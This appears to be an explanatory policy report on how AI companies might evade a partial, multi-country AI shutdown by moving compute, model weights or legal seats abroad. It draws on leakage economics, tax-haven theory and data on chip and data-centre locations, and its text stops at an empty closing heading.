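# Moving AI abroad to escape a shutdown that not every country joins

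## What a partial shutdown is and what could move

A partial shutdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt, or a tight restriction, on training or using AI systems that binds some states and not others. A state that enforces the shutdown is a halting state, and a state that does not is an outside state. AI work depends on machines, files and people, all of which can cross borders, so a company under a halt at home may try to carry on abroad. The halt's effectiveness would then depend on what it forbids and, to a large degree, on who controls the supply of chips.

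Politicians and companies began to discuss such halts seriously in 2026, and pressure for a national halt is building without a treaty to match it. On 12 September, within nine hours of one another, the leaders of rival AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Eleven days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.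 That week, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Much of the opposition concerns China. US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to Chinese developers, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those developers are already abroad and would carry on regardless. A separate worry is that the halt itself would push work out of the country. Economists measure this effect with a leakage rate, which is the rise in an activity in outside states divided by the fall in halting states that caused it. If halting states cut their AI computing by 100 units and computing elsewhere rises by 30 as a result, the leakage rate is 30%. Leakage includes a data centre that a Chinese laboratory builds to serve customers whom an American company had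 to drop, but not work the laboratory would have done anyway. That work still limits what the halt can achieve.

### What AI work needs

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers stored in a file. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and compute, and adds the skilled people who combine them. Compute here means the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A large training run often takes thousands of chips wired together in one cluster, which draws a great deal of electricity.

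To run a model, an operator loads its weights onto chips, which calculate a response to each request. A single copy needs far fewer chips than training the model did. But a company with many users has to run many copies at once, so a popular service also fills data centres.

A company that wants to leave can move its compute, its weights and its operations. Compute is physical, so someone has to buy the chips, ship them, and find a building with enough power. Weights are a file, so a copy can go abroad while the original stays put, and a halting state cannot recall the copy. Operations are the rest of the developer: its staff, money, contracts, customers and legal seat. These can move separately, so a company can register in a new country while all its engineers stay where they are.

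Weights, people and chips are not equally easy to hold back. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government can keep physical chips from a user, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. A developer that moves abroad needs weights (or the means to train new ones), people and chips all at the same time, so a state enforcing the shutdown can stop the project by denying it any one of them, most likely chips.

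### Four kinds of halt

"Shutdown" covers several different rules. The one that treaty drafters have worked out in most detail is a cap on training, which forbids anyone to train a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the initial limit at 10²⁴ operations. If an H100, a chip that many developers used at the time, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, one chip would take about 80 years to reach the cap and a thousand would take about a month.

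A ban on running certain models goes further, since it reaches systems that already exist. The same article of Miotti's draft also prohibits the deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the cap. Leading models had passed that size by 2023, so the treaty would have taken products off the market. US officials have also singled out particular models. In the summer of 2026, fears about cyberattacks drove them to improvise regulation twice, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

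A ban on research limits what people may work on, whatever hardware they use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would restrict research that could advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

Finally, a government can limit the building of data centres, as some towns and counties have done. The pending *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI product safety, jobs and the environment. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips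 tend to need. Data centres already in service could keep running.

Each rule leaves a different gap. A training cap alone would let a company train its next model abroad and sell it at home. A ban only on running models would let it keep training at home and serve foreign customers from a foreign data centre. A building limit freezes capacity in the halting state and pushes growth elsewhere. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September would close the most obvious of these gaps, because it forbids both developing and deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the penalties for circumvention as up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company, but these would deter only people and companies that the halting state can reach.

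### Ways of leaving

Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving an activity, or its legal seat, to a state whose rules are looser. A driver who lives near a border does this by filling the tank on the side where fuel tax is lower. The filling station on that side benefits, and so does the government that taxes it. A haven is an outside state in the same position as that government. It hosts activity that other states restrict, and often tries to attract it.

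An AI company can engage in arbitrage by physically relocating. It ships chips to an outside state, or buys new ones there, and some of the staff follow. This is slow, expensive and fairly visible. Changing the company's legal seat is mostly paperwork. The parent company might re-register in a small island state, for example, while the engineers and machines stay where they are. Remote use requires no move, because staff in the halting state rent computers in an outside state over the internet. Only data crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

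Which of these works depends on how the halting state has written its rule. If the rule applies to territory ("no training runs above the cap in this country"), a company can quickly get round it through remote use, but moving its legal seat doesn't help if its data centre stays in the country. If the rule applies to persons ("no company or resident of this country may train above the cap anywhere"), remote use breaches it, and to escape it the company must change its nationality or its staff must emigrate.

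### Three cases

A partial shutdown could involve almost any set of states, but three cases differ in ways that matter for leakage.

In a single-market halt, a large market that does not control chip supply halts alone. The European Union is the natural example. Developers elsewhere go on buying the newest chips, and a European developer who joins them abroad can buy the same chips. The EU's main lever is its customers, since it can refuse to let a company sell to them. (The example is not a perfect one. ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, is Dutch. The case assumes that the EU leaves ASML's exports alone; if it used them as a weapon, it would have a good deal more power over outside states.)

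In a US-only halt, the United States halts while China and others do not. Washington could try to deny hardware to a company that leaves, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the government already uses export controls to decide who may buy them. These controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to a foreign place or person. Section 4 of the data centre bill would forbid exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. American control over new supply is strong but incomplete, because the factories that make most of these chips are in Taiwan and China produces chips of its own. The United States has only weak control over hardware that is already abroad.

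In a chip-controlling coalition, the United States and China join the shutdown, as do the states that make advanced chips and chip-making machines, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Sastry and colleagues stress that a few firms dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication. A handful of governments could therefore cut off nearly all new supply. A developer who fled would have to rely on chips already in the haven, smuggled chips, or whatever a new chip industry could produce after years of work.

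The cases differ mainly in whether a company that moves abroad can get chips there. Weights are equally easy to copy in every case, and a lawyer can re-register a company just as quickly. None of this makes the coalition likely. In an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the coordination needed for even a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

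### What "robust" could mean

People who argue about whether a partial shutdown would work often have different goals in mind, and the same move abroad can defeat one goal but barely affect another.

The most demanding goal is to prevent any dangerous project anywhere. MIRI's draft is based on this goal and says, "Dangerous AI development by anyone anywhere threatens everyone everywhere." If that is right, the leakage rate is a poor guide to whether the halt is working. Leakage of 2% could defeat the halt if it all ends up in one well-equipped data centre, while leakage of 40% might not if it is scattered among hundreds of small operators.

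A more modest goal is delay, measured by how much later the first developer anywhere reaches some dangerous capability than someone would have without the halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reasons in these terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects pull ahead. Relocation leaves less room to slow down, because engineers who emigrate shorten the lead, and the runner-up could erase it with a copy of the best weights. The international agreements that Amodei proposes range from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, through a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves, to a full pause, which Amodei considers the hardest to achieve. Huamani and Chan report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who backs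 a slower pace, told followers that it does not mean stopping.

The third goal is only to reduce the total amount of AI activity. It suits harms that grow with volume, such as the greenhouse gas emissions and lost jobs that the data centre bill lists among its concerns. The leakage rate is close to the right measure for emissions. At a rate of 30%, roughly 70% of the cut remains, if power is equally clean in both places. But some of the bill's concerns are local. If a data centre moves to another continent, it stops pushing up electricity bills in the town it left, so the residents get what they wanted even at a leakage rate of 100%.

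None of the three goals addresses who ends up doing the work. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that unilateral or badly coordinated slowdowns could reduce safety overall if less cautious developers press ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A US-only halt would hit Anthropic hard, which is a reason to check its warning against evidence but not to dismiss it.

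### Evidence from other industries

There is no direct evidence, because no major AI power had enacted a general halt by December 2026. But there is a long record of how people reacted to other rules that stopped at a border. Banks and companies booked money offshore. Shipowners turned to open registries, which accept foreign owners and are better known as flags of convenience. Broadcasters and computer hosts looked for places beyond the reach of the law. Operators of energy-intensive computers faced local bans, and Chinese AI companies faced American chip controls. Some of these episodes are natural experiments, in which researchers can compare places where a rule applied with places where it did not.

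Each comparison fits some kinds of move and not others. A shipowner can change a ship's flag by filing a few forms, without changing its route. This resembles a change of legal seat, but we can learn little from it about how fast anyone could move ten thousand chips to new data centers. It also matters whether the people who left could still serve their old customers, and whether a few powerful states controlled something they needed. A small leak could also do more damage with AI than with taxes. A country that loses a tenth of its corporate profits to a tax haven can still tax the rest, but a tenth of the world's AI compute, gathered in one haven, might be enough for the project the shutdown was meant to prevent.

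## Theory: when activity moves and when it matters

How much of the world's compute gathers in one haven depends on what companies gain by moving there, and the way AI does harm determines whether a given share, such as a tenth, is too much. Economists have studied both problems, mostly for taxes, pollution and disease, and their models apply to AI with some adjustments.

### What raises the leakage rate

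Written as a formula:

leakage rate = rise in outside states because of the halt ÷ fall in halting states

The world total then falls by the cut in the halting states multiplied by (1 − leakage rate).

A company has reason to move when:

gain from moving > cost of moving + host's fee + (chance of detection × penalty)

The gain from moving is what the company could earn abroad minus what it could earn at home under the halt. Suppose that gain is $5 billion, the move costs $2 billion, the host state takes $1 billion, and the company faces a one-in-five chance of a $5 billion penalty. The expected cost is $4 billion, so the company moves. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to one in two, the expected cost rises to $5.5 billion and the company stays. These numbers differ from company to company, so leakage usually rises or falls gradually.

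Other things being equal, a strict halt pushes more activity abroad than a mild one because it raises the gain from leaving. A company under a full ban loses all of its business by staying, while one that may still sell its older models at home loses only part of it. How hard it is to leave depends on what has to move. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, point out that evasion is hard for businesses with large physical assets, which a state can seize, and easy for digital services such as online gambling, which a company can supply from anywhere. An AI developer has features of both, since its data centres are hard to move but its model weights are easy to move.

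More willing hosts also mean more leakage, because a developer needs only one. If each of 100 outside states had an independent 3% chance of agreeing to host a banned project, the chance that at least one would agree is about 95%. With five states, it is 14%. Real states' decisions are not independent, since a great power can pressure many of them at once. The number of states with enough electricity and chips to host a large project therefore matters a great deal. Competition among hosts also lowers the fee. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to taxes on data centres: companies may shift where they train and run models, and jurisdictions that adopt the tax together would lose less.

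Compute can leak without any company moving. Suppose chip factories are running at full capacity and the EU halts alone. The chips that European companies stop ordering go to the next customers in the queue, so leakage of new compute could approach 100%. In a US-only halt, an export ban would block some of these sales. A coalition that controls the chip supply could prevent most of them by making fewer chips.

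### Total effort and weakest links

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a stable climate. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished such goods by how individual contributions combine, and Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to treaties. Barrett gives examples in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because only the sum of emissions matters. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts, the disease would still exist. (Barrett's third type needs a single best effort. One capable country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of everyone.)

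This difference determines how much a few absent states matter. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, so an agreement can do without them. An eradication campaign has to include every country where the disease survives.

Whether limiting AI is a total-effort or a weakest-link problem depends on the harm. Limiting emissions or job losses is a total-effort problem. But if the harm comes from any one project that passes a threshold of capability, the result depends on the country with the weakest limits, and the measure to track is the size of the largest project anywhere.

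Much of the theoretical work on superintelligence assumes a threshold of this sort. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose to race or pause, and a catastrophe can ruin both even if only one races. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise assumes that no country could shield itself from the risk. Because this is a premise in both works, neither provides evidence for it. For misuse of a stolen model, the threshold may be very low, since running a single copy takes few chips.

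An AI halt is easier to maintain than a smallpox eradication campaign in one respect. A poor country can undermine eradication by doing nothing, but to undermine a halt by training a new model, a state has to assemble chips, power and engineers, which most states cannot do alone. The halt therefore needs the cooperation of only the few states that could host such a project, and chip controls reduce their number.

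Hirshleifer argued that people shirk less in weakest-link problems, where one person's lapse harms everyone, including the person who lapsed. An outside state that believes in the danger therefore has a selfish reason to join the halt. A state that doubts the danger sees only the business it could win by staying out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that theorists disagree about which game best describes the choices states face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each would rather hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, so a partial halt might grow if others can verify it.

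### A worked example

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and a dangerous training run needs 300 unit-months, so all the world's compute together could finish it in 3 months. States with 90 units halt, and the outsiders pool their 10 units, which would take 30 months. If 5% of the halted chips, or 4.5 units, reach the outsiders, they have 14.5 units and finish in about 21 months. The halt then loses about a third of the 27-month delay it would have caused, even though the world's active compute is still down by more than 85%, because the leaked chips increase the outsiders' stock by 45%.

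The example overstates the delay from the halt because it assumes that, without the halt, every chip in the world would work on one run. If the largest project before the halt had 20 units, it would have needed 15 months, so the halt adds only 15 months of delay, and the leak removes more than nine of them. On the other hand, the outsiders may not pool their chips, which would lengthen the delay. Three rivals with equal shares of the original 10 units would need 90 months each.

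The figures change much more once algorithms improve, because better training methods reach the same result with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated a roughly two- to sixfold improvement per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses data from 2012 to 2023, when the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (uncertainty range 4.5 to 14.3 months).

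If the outsiders start at once and can apply each improvement to the run as it arrives, the time they need is:

months = ln(1 + k × 300 ÷ C) ÷ k

Here C is their compute in units, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the monthly growth rate of efficiency (0.693 divided by the halving time in months). The results, in months, are:

| Compute needed for the same result | No halt (100 units) | Halt, no leak (10 units) | Halt, 5% leak (14.5 units) |
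|---|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 3.0 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| Halves every 12 months | 2.8 | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Halves every 8.4 months | 2.7 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| Falls to a sixth every 12 months | 2.5 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

At the 8.4-month rate, better algorithms alone cut the outsiders' time from 30 months to 15, a bigger reduction than the leak caused. The leak then cuts another three months. If the outsiders cannot change methods mid-run, their best option is to wait 11 months and then train for 12, so they still finish in 23 months.

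Algorithms may not improve that fast for outsiders with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. But a run of that size is a hundred-millionth of the cap in Miotti's draft treaty, and a haven with a tenth of the world's compute would work on a far larger scale.

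*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated higher efficiency gains than earlier studies, though its figures were broadly consistent with theirs. AI systems now also do some of the research. Tadepalli simulated whether this could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no new chips or researchers, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, which Tadepalli identifies as the largest source of uncertainty in the result. This also makes it uncertain whether freezing outsiders' supply of chips would contain them.

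In the example so far, the outsiders' compute is fixed, which is roughly what a coalition that controls chips would aim for. In the other two cases, outsiders could keep buying or making chips. If their 10 units doubled every six months, they would finish in 13 months without better algorithms and in about 10 months with them. A halt in a single market is even weaker, because the halting state may own little of the world's compute. If it held 10 of the 100 units, the outsiders would need 3.3 months instead of 3, and preventing leaks would hardly matter.

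A US-only halt raises the separate question of how soon a rival would catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind a leader that stops. At first the follower makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12 months as an input from an AI Futures Project scenario, so it is not evidence about China. It is more informative to compare this with the case where the follower has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months. Chips that move abroad could therefore shorten an American lead considerably, as could engineers who take ideas with them. Gan also finds that, while the follower races, some domestic rules that reduce the leader's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world. This gives some theoretical support to Anthropic's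 warning about unilateral slowdowns, although it depends on the same illustrative numbers.

### Closing havens one at a time

States that join the shutdown could try to stop activity from moving abroad by persuading havens to close. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) studied this problem for offshore finance in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* and concluded that closing havens one by one can cost more than it is worth.

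The model has two havens and one high-tax country, which can also stand for a group of countries acting together. The country first offers the havens money to close. It then sets its tax, and any haven still open sets a fee for hiding capital from that tax. Some capital never leaves home. Some will go only to one haven, perhaps because of language or distance, and the rest goes wherever the charge is lowest.

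In an example with $1 trillion of savings and a 3% tax, $600 billion always stays at home, two havens each have $100 billion of loyal money, and the remaining $200 billion is fully mobile. Each haven can earn $3 billion by charging its loyal clients the full 3%. Both also want the mobile money, so they undercut each other until neither can expect to earn more than $3 billion. If one haven closes, the other can charge 3% on $300 billion and earn $9 billion.

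A haven that expects to go on competing will therefore close for $3 billion. A joint offer, which pays out only if both havens accept, costs the country $6 billion. But if the country buys out one haven first, the other stands to become a monopolist and will demand at least $9 billion to close, bringing the total to $12 billion. Suppose the government values each dollar of revenue at $1.50, because raising money through other taxes also does damage. It would then pay at most $8 billion to close both havens, which is enough for the joint offer but not for buying them out one at a time. Elsayyad and Konrad prove that this holds generally in their model whenever the country prefers to keep its tax high. They also show that closing only one haven leaves the country worse off than closing none.

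They therefore prefer a "big bang", a single agreement that binds every haven at once. If that is impossible, they advise approaching the largest haven first, which lowers the total cost. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) later found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that deposits moved to havens without treaties, as one would expect from this reasoning.

AI differs from the model's assumptions in two ways that make havens easier to close. First, an AI haven can take in only as much work as its chips and power stations allow, whereas a tax haven can take in almost any amount of money. If the coalition controlled chips, the last haven might have a monopoly on a service it could barely supply. Second, the coalition could threaten to cut off a haven's chips, whereas Elsayyad and Konrad assume, for simplicity, that the country can only offer havens money.

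The havens in the model also care only about income. That may describe a small state that rents out land and electricity, but China has military and economic reasons to develop AI that no plausible payment would outweigh. In a halt limited to the EU's single market, the havens would include both China and the United States, and the EU could hardly buy out either. However, a host may fear having an AI project on its own soil, which would make it cheaper to persuade than a tax haven, which has no such fear of bank accounts.

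The weakest-link problem gives the last haven more bargaining power than it has in the model. A tax haven that stays open costs other countries some revenue, and that loss limits what they will pay to close it. If one remaining AI haven could cause a catastrophe, the halting states might pay almost anything, and the haven's government could hold out for much more than the fees it would lose by closing. The case for closing all havens together is therefore stronger for AI than for tax, provided that a single project could cause the catastrophe.

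### How regulators and companies respond to each other

Investors in Elsayyad and Konrad's model go where hiding money is cheapest. Lancieri and colleagues give companies a larger role. They describe regulation, without equations, as a repeated game in three steps. First, a government restricts conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply or move the activity abroad while still serving their old customers. Finally, the government tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. The game can end with no rule, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

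Google Books shows how such a move can work. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and then offered the service to Europeans. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it happened elsewhere. Similarly, if a country capped AI training only within its borders, companies could train abroad and still offer their services at home. Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless think evasion is fairly rare, because companies know a government can respond by extending its law.

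That reassurance is weaker for a halt. A company can comply with ordinary regulation and stay in business, so moving is often not worth the trouble. Complying with a full halt means closing the business, so more companies will try moving abroad.

Lancieri and colleagues expect national AI rules to stay fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They acknowledge that a consensus that AI threatens humanity could change this and lead to safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. They also expect data to replace chips as the main bottleneck in AI. If they are right, a coalition that controls chips would lose much of its power over states outside it. Developers have kept buying more compute, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

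### Races to the bottom and to the top

A company can help create a haven by sharing its gains from moving with a host government, in jobs or tax revenue, which gives that government a reason to loosen its rules. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its terms. If states keep undercutting one another like this, the result is a race to the bottom. Large countries can take part too. In ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that companies may have read President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI as an invitation to shift operations to the United States.

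Companies sometimes win looser rules without moving. Lancieri and colleagues report that technology companies invoked the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. Fear of leakage can weaken a halt before it starts, even if the leakage would have been small.

Competition can also pull standards upwards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict rules on car exhaust, which carmakers and other states later adopted. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs too much. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, for example, Apple put them on new iPhones everywhere. In *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'*, Bertuzzi and Miller (2026) see both effects in AI. California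 hosts most of the leading companies, so its laws can shape their products from the start, and Europe is too profitable a market to give up easily.

The Brussels effect needs a large market, a capable regulator, a target that cannot easily move away and a product that companies would rather sell in one version everywhere. Few European customers would move abroad to use an AI service, but companies can easily move training runs. They can also easily offer different AI services in different regions. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta withheld new AI models from Europe while releasing them elsewhere. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely, partly because other governments have too much at stake to let the EU set the rules.

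A halt would be even harder to export than a safety standard. A company that adopts a European charging port worldwide can still sell phones, but one that accepts a European ban worldwide gives up the product. It would rather switch the service off in Europe and carry on elsewhere. The EU could discourage this by barring a company from selling anything in Europe, including its older models, if it trains above the cap anywhere. The company would then have to weigh all its European revenue against the new model. That might restrain an American company with millions of European users, but it would have little effect on a laboratory with no European customers.

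## Engineering evidence: how fast chips, weights and staff can move

A company weighing its European revenue against a new model would also have to consider how soon it could operate elsewhere. It could send a copy of the model abroad within an hour, and its key staff could follow within days. But a new data centre usually takes two to three years to build, and most existing ones are in the United States.

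### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the hardware-tracking research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share is still rising. A Taiwanese news report on the same research gives 78% for the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models, so its share of computing power is much lower. The European Union had less than 5% in 2025 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*).

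On these shares, a halt by the EU alone leaves at least 95 of every 100 units of compute in outside states. In the earlier worked example, that delays the dangerous training run by about five days. A US-only halt leaves about 28 units outside the US, ten of them in China. A coalition that includes the US and China leaves about 18, before subtracting whatever Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold.

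A machine can be in one country and its owner from another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither ownership nor location alone gives a government control. For compute, though, the United States has both. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. A US halt that bound American companies everywhere would also cover the machines they own abroad.

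The largest sites are American too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824. For scale, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reckon that New Carlisle has more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

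Elsewhere, companies and governments have announced far more than they have built. Amazon already runs cloud data centres in the Middle East, and Iranian drones damaged three of them on 1 March 2026. The giant Gulf projects are less far along. In May 2025, President Trump announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a deal to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and over $80 billion of investment agreements with Saudi Arabia (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). Fifteen months later, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) still qualified the Gulf data centres with "if realized".

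Huawei already uses its own Ascend chips in its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The American company Colt has opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai, six years after it bought the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major operating cluster in South Korea or Australia as of June 2026, and construction had not begun on any of the "AI gigafactories" that the EU plans to support. A developer who fled at the end of 2026 would find few large buildings abroad with spare power and space.

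### Copying a model and running it

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second the transfer takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

That takes about 13 minutes, or 27 if each number is stored in two bytes. Even a home connection of 100 megabits a second would finish the one-terabyte copy within a day.

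Running the copy requires enough chips to hold it in memory. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) lists a chip with 141 gigabytes of fast memory that draws up to 700 watts, and a newer one with 288 gigabytes that draws up to 1,400. The model fits on eight of the older chips or four of the newer ones, with a little memory left over for the conversation. Either set draws up to 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. One user, or a small gang, could therefore run a leading model from a single cabinet.

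The same cabinet can answer many people at once, because the chips process requests in batches. If each cabinet can handle 100 people, and 1% of a service's 10 million users are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, the service needs 1,000 cabinets, or 8,000 of the older chips, which draw 5.6 megawatts before cooling. These assumptions are round numbers, and AI agents that work for hours would push the total much higher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which serves far more people and also does research and training, uses the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips.

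Training a successor takes far more computation than running the existing model. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the cap in Miotti's draft treaty, would take the single cabinet about 5,000 years at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. The 8,000 chips behind the ten-million-user service would need five years, and 100,000 chips just under five months.

A haven with a copied model can therefore use that model long before it can build a better one. That is enough to defeat a halt meant to keep one dangerous model away from criminals. The copy would weaken a halt aimed at the next generation of models much less. It would still save the haven from having to catch up, and adapting it to new tasks takes far less compute than training it did.

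### Moving chips or building a new site

Aircraft could carry the chips for a large training run fairly quickly. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and fill 15 to 20 flights by a large cargo plane. The chips would then need a building, a network to connect them and a lot of electricity. Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, has roughly 230,000 chips and a capacity of about 300 megawatts (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*). At the same 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 130 megawatts.

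Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20% to peak demand at the big cloud companies' sites and 40% elsewhere. At 20%, New Carlisle's total is about 1,240 megawatts. A hot climate makes cooling more expensive but hardly rules a country out. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a hot climate costs a 100-megawatt site $60 million out of a lifetime value of about $10 billion.

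Colossus 1 also holds the record for speed. xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company's own account, says that people had told xAI to expect 24 months. It finished in four, then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. Other projects have taken much longer, as these figures show:

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Arithmetic above |
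| Build Colossus 1, first phase | 122 days | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Power the first 147 megawatts at Abilene | 13 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Typical large site, from approval to first running chips: UAE | 22 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same: United States | 24 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same: United Kingdom | 34 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
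| The same: Germany | 42 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Wait for a large transformer in North America | Over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

The country figures are rough medians, and they understate the total time needed. They leave out the early search for land and permits, and the further year or so that a 100-megawatt site needs to reach full capacity. They also exclude delays from the war with Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could add six months to a year in the UAE. For the largest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Those builders had willing suppliers, which a company fleeing its own government might lack.

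Electricity causes most of the delay. Grids in many countries have long queues for new connections, and the transformers that link a large site to high-voltage lines are scarce and custom-made. Some developers install gas turbines on site in the meantime because delay is expensive. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

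A country needs more than cheap power to become a haven for AI companies. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. Doubts about contracts, laws and access to finance hold back most energy-rich developing countries. A company facing closure at home might accept a less reliable host than an ordinary customer would, but its lenders might not.

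Developers could avoid these obstacles quickly by renting machines that are already running abroad, as Chinese companies have done. Distance is a small obstacle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that a model takes far longer to generate an answer than to send it across the globe. Brookings gives more weight to being near users, but agrees that training can happen almost anywhere. In a single-market halt, a European developer could rent American chips and continue working. After a US-only halt, the departing companies would have to bid for the 28% of compute outside the country, much of which American firms own.

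### Why old chips stay behind

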